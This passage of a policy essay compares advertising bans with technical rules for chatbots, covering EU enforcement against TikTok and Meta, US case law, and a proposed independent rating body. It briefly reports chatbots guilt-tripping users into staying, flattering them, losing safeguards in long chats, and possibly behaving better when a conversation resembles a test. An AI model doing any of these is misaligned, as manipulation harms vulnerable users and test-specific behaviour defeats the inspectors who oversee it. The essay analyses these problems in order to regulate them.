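| Free use without ads | 600 million |
| Free use with less personalised ads | About 860 million |

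Paying users have the most influence, because each one reduces OpenAI's advertising income and adds a subscription it could lose. But almost nobody chooses the paid option on news websites.

Subscribers could also protect free users. If the change cost OpenAI 12 cents per subscriber, or 0.6% of a $20 fee, the company would lose money overall and drop the change for free users too. Advertising still supplies so little of OpenAI's revenue that, for now, the effort to keep subscribers may shape the shared model more than ads do.

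OpenAI could also treat the plans differently without training a second model, for example by instructing the model not to bring up products to subscribers. A requirement to offer an ad-free plan doesn't oblige it to. A legislator who wants subscribers to get different answers would have to add a technical rule, such as a ban on using ad clicks to train any model subscribers use.

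## Which kind of rule is easier to enforce?

A ban on training chatbots on ad clicks would be hard to enforce, because users can't tell from an answer which data shaped it. A ban on showing ads to children would be much easier, since a single screenshot can reveal a breach. Revenue rules are generally easier to enforce than technical rules, but how specific a rule is matters even more. For example, an inspector can more easily check whether a chatbot reminds a child to take a break than whether a platform profiled her to choose an ad.

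| | No ads for minors | No profiled ads for minors | Break reminder for minors every three hours | No harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Revenue | Revenue | Technical | Technical |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, from one ad | Only by comparing many accounts | Yes, from one long chat | Sometimes, but rarely the harm |
| What must a regulator prove? | The ad, and that the company knew the user's age | Also how the company chose the ad | The missing reminder, and that the company knew the user's age | Technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm |
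| How can a company avoid it? | Promote products without selling ads | Call its ads contextual | Send the reminder, then beg the child to stay | Switch to a subtler technique |
| Does it survive a new model? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but somebody has to test again |
| What does an error cost? | Income that pays for free use | Part of that income | A moment's annoyance | Possibly, helpful warmth |

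### What outsiders can see

An ad earns money only if consumers see it, so anyone with an account can find it. How the company chose the ad is harder to establish. In the TikTok audit, the simulated minors saw too few formal ads to determine whether TikTok had profiled them.

Some technical breaches are as easy to see as an ad. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). One image can be enough to start a case. It is also easy to test whether a chatbot pleads with users to stay, because the tester knows to look for this when saying goodbye.

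Emotional dependency is much harder to see. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, and the harm may appear only after months.

A chatbot may also behave worse as a conversation goes on. In a test Goutbeek cites, researchers posing as 13-year-olds got ChatGPT to explain self-harm within two minutes. They got a detailed suicide plan only after 65 minutes, so an inspector who stopped after half an hour would have missed it.

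### Proving manipulation under the AI Act

To enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation, a regulator has to prove four things: a manipulative or deceptive technique, distorted behaviour, an impaired decision, and actual or likely significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a case fails if any one is missing. If a regulator had a 70% chance of proving each, and the four were independent, it would win about 24% of its cases.

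Purpose is less of an obstacle to enforcement than Goutbeek feared, because under the European Commission's guidelines the ban doesn't require human intent to deceive (DLA Piper, 2025). But the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company could still contest this.

Distortion is harder to prove, because a regulator has to show what the user would have done otherwise. The best evidence would be an experiment in which some users get a plea to stay and others get a friendly goodbye. Companies routinely run such experiments, so a regulator should ask for their results before designing its own. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines also leave "lawful persuasion" outside the ban, which gives companies another defence.

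Proving significant harm is probably the greatest obstacle. Someone who lost her job after months of late-night chats may have been depressed before she downloaded the app, which makes it hard to show that the app was the cause. Goutbeek adds that the harm requirement is a poor fit for political and commercial influence. A person who changes parties or brands hasn't necessarily been harmed, even if a company that can sway millions of people has gained a worrying amount of power.

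No regulator appears to have announced a case under the manipulation ban, but enforcement has barely begun, so this is weak evidence that the ban is unworkable. The ban took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it applied only from 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission report. Since then, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrections (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). National authorities also have a large part in enforcement, and many were late. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points.

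### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The DSA cases on addictive design are a better guide to how technical rules work in practice, because the Commission has pursued them for more than two years. It has published preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, but no final decision.

| Case | Investigation opened | Preliminary findings | Final decision, if it takes another 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
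| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | July 2027 |
| Meta, addictive design | May 2024 | 10 July 2026 | December 2027 |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | April 2028 |

The last column is based on the Commission's case against the social network X, which took about 17 months from preliminary findings to a decision, according to Julian Morgan's *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). That timeline may be too optimistic, because the X decision concerned paid blue ticks, the site's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, which are all easier to check than whether scrolling harms people. Appeals could add several more years.

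The European Commission's first findings against TikTok concerned features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations less "engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

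The November findings directly address what TikTok optimises for. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to what users say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). An official described the investigation as "addressing a business model". Yet TikTok could meet these demands and still sell the same ads, so the case tests whether a technical rule can change what a company optimises for.

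Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained TikTok's internal documents. One official said the investigators hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm. This is encouraging for regulating chatbots, whose developers often can't explain a particular answer. But the investigators spent two and a half years developing their methods, and a video feed is easier to sample than private conversations.

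Morgan doubts that the addictive-design cases would survive in court. The DSA requires very large platforms to reduce "systemic risks" to people's well-being, but it doesn't mention autoplay or infinite scroll. A company can argue that it couldn't have known it had to switch them off. Morgan thinks the Commission should first publish guidelines, as it did on protecting minors. The objection seems strong against a fine for past conduct but weaker against an order to change the design.

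Verfassungsblog also notes that a company can end a DSA case sooner by offering changes that the Commission makes binding. TikTok did this in 2024 with TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, which they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU, and the case ended in 105 days. The rewards were new and easy to describe, whereas the "For You" feed is TikTok's main product. A settlement about the feed could also be too modest. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls for binding rules instead of quick fixes. The Commission's finding that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while supports her view.

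The Commission moved faster against Meta's revenue model than against addictive design. It opened its case on personalised ads in March 2024 and fined Meta 13 months later, while the case on addictive design took almost 26 months to reach preliminary findings. In the advertising case, the Commission had to show that Meta had not offered the required alternative, but it didn't have to prove that anyone had been harmed. However, more than 19 months after the fine, it doesn't appear to have decided whether Meta's current options comply. A simple revenue rule is also of little use if nobody checks compliance, as happened with loot boxes in Belgium.

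### Compliance with chatbot laws

There is almost no public evidence on whether companies obey the American laws on companion chatbots, which are at most about a year old. California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but companies don't have to start reporting to the state on how they handle suicidal users until July 2027.

A tester could check the required reminders in an afternoon by chatting for more than three hours, although nobody appears to have published a survey of compliance. Checking whether a company took "reasonable measures" against manipulation, as SB 1119 will require, takes far more work, because a tester can see the chatbot's manipulative messages but not what the company did to prevent them. Testers also have to work out which apps each law covers. Gluck and Fryc note that states define "chatbot" in widely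 different ways, so an app may have to show reminders in one state but not in another.

### Loopholes and new models

Companies can avoid a revenue rule by restructuring payments. British advisers replaced commissions with ongoing fees, and a cosmetics company can pay an influencer instead of TikTok. If a law banned paid recommendations in chatbots, an airline might buy a "data partnership" from a chatbot company, whose chatbot might then mention the airline more often. A regulator would have to prove that the airline was paying for recommendations.

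A company can get around a technical rule without trying to. If it rewards a model for keeping people talking but penalises it for pleading with them to stay, training will favour other ways of keeping them talking. This is a good reason to regulate the reward as well as the behaviour, although an outsider would need the company's records to check what was rewarded.

A ban on ads needs no new evidence when a company replaces its model, whereas a test of the chatbot's behaviour has to be repeated because the new version may behave differently. Some technical rules may also miss new products. The EU's code of practice applies its manipulation duties only to models above a threshold of computing power, but Goutbeek points out that people became intensely attached to much weaker models.

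New sources of income can make revenue rules outdated, too. An AI agent that buys a family's groceries could earn a commission from the supermarket without showing an ad. A law that defines advertising as a message on a screen would not cover that commission.

### The cost of a mistake

If a government bans ads in a chatbot that treats people well, free users may get fewer messages and worse answers with little benefit. That mistake is harmful but fairly easy to reverse, because the company can start selling ads again as soon as the government lifts the ban.

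A mistake in a technical rule can deprive people of help. Goutbeek cites research in which GPT-5 suggested a follow-up in 99% of cases where users reported mental distress. A ban on prolonging conversations could treat all of these suggestions as violations, although asking a desperate person to keep talking is sometimes the right response. Mistakes in narrow rules do less harm. An unnecessary break reminder takes a second of the user's time, though reminders may not achieve much even when they are needed.

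### What American courts allow

In the United States, the First Amendment limits both kinds of rule, but restrictions on advertising are more likely to survive in court. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government can restrict truthful advertising for legal products if it has a substantial interest and the restriction directly serves that interest and is no more extensive than necessary. For most other speech, rules based on content have to meet a much stricter standard, and few do.

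A ban on all chatbot ads for adults might fail because a court could ask why labels weren't enough. Even a ban on only profiled ads could be struck down. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. The law's main weakness was that it let others, such as researchers, use the same records. A law that allowed a company to use people's chats for everything except advertising would be open to a similar challenge. Limiting the use of chats for most purposes would be legally safer but more burdensome. Courts would probably be more lenient if the law protected only children.

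The law on feeds is less settled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the main part of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, but it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default because that rule depended on the content of what the platform displayed.

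Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

Whether a technical rule survives a legal challenge may depend on its wording. A ban on claiming to feel emotions restricts what a chatbot may say, so it is vulnerable if courts treat the output as speech. A state could defend a time limit, or a ban on training chatbots to prolong conversations, as a rule about conduct because neither mentions what the chatbot may say. Courts have not fully tested either argument for chatbots.

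Age checks have become easier to defend since *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages. But that case concerned material that states may keep from children, and flattery isn't in that category.

People can also sue over harmful design without waiting for a new law. Leibniz-HBI's *Meta and Alphabet Are Liable for Addictive Design* (2026) reports two American court rulings against the companies, on 25 and 26 March. Such cases can compensate individuals and deter companies, but judges and juries must decide, years later, what a safe design would have been.

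### A crash test for chatbots

Goutbeek wants an independent body to test AI companions and publish ratings, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has rated the safety of new cars since 1997. Before then, EU law required only a basic frontal crash test, and buyers could hardly compare how safe cars were. Euro NCAP introduced harder tests and summarised the results as star ratings. It cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it.

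The proportion of serious injuries is 23% lower in cars with five stars in safety tests than in cars with two. Careful drivers may prefer cars with good ratings, so the tests may not account for the whole difference. More interestingly, Goutbeek reports that the car industry improved its cars after claiming there was little room for improvement.

The body would test whether chatbots make users feel guilty for leaving, flatter them, or lose their safeguards in long conversations. Its findings could be used in cases under the AI Act, the DSA and the DFA. Goutbeek also wants the law to stop companies from obstructing testers, such as through their terms of service, and to require companies to show customers their ratings. He would consider having the EU's AI Office run the tests, but notes that the office is already short of resources.

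The proposal would make technical rules much easier to enforce, because a regulator could start from a standard measurement instead of inventing one for each case. But chatbots are harder to test than cars. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who runs 200 conversations has an 82% chance of missing it, and would need to run about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Software can run that many, but it can't easily imitate someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot for a year.

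Companies could also prepare for the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. A chatbot might likewise behave better in conversations that resemble a test, even if nobody planned it. Testers would have to keep some test conversations secret, as the Commission did with TikTok, and compare their results with anonymised records from real users.

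Ratings may also put less pressure on chatbot companies than on carmakers. Car buyers don't want to crash, but many people enjoy flattery, and some would choose a chatbot despite a one-star rating. Parents, schools and employers are more likely to care about ratings, so ratings would probably help children and office workers most and lonely adults least.

### An advertising ban with a way out

Legislators could combine both kinds of rule by banning ads in a chatbot unless it passes a test. Goutbeek's main proposal works this way.

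The great advantage of a conditional ban is speed. TikTok would earn nothing from ads until it met the condition, whereas under the DSA it keeps its feed and its income while the Commission spends years building a case. Before the holiday season, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in about $5.5 million a day. The maximum DSA fine, 6% of yearly revenue, would be about $3 billion for OpenAI, or 18 months of that advertising income, but OpenAI would pay it years later, if at all.

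A conditional ban would also do less damage than a general one. Suppose 30 of 100 chatbots manipulate their users, and a test catches 80% of those 30 but wrongly fails 10% of the other 70. A general ban would remove ads from all 100, while a conditional ban would remove them from 24 manipulative chatbots and only seven harmless ones. However, the other six manipulative chatbots would keep their ads, and their makers could advertise that they had passed the test.

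Goutbeek's test, which rules out simulated empathy, seems badly chosen, because a company could pass it by making its chatbot cold towards a grieving user. A better test would count specific harmful behaviours, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye or encouraging their delusions. The company would have to repeat the test after every substantial change to the model.

A rule that lets companies sell ads only if their chatbots pass a behaviour test would not affect a manipulative chatbot without ads, such as Replika. The law would therefore also have to ban the worst behaviour for all companies, and apply the stricter test only to those that want to sell ads.

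In the United States, the condition could also weaken the legal case for the ban. A court might accept a limit on advertising but object if a company could escape it only by changing what its chatbot says. A test of how the company trains its model would be easier to defend in court than a list of forbidden sentences.

Legislators could use the star rating as the test, for example by allowing ads only in chatbots with four stars or more. That would give companies a strong reason to improve, but also a reason to sue over every lost star. Euro NCAP can revise its tests freely partly because carmakers don't need its permission to sell cars.
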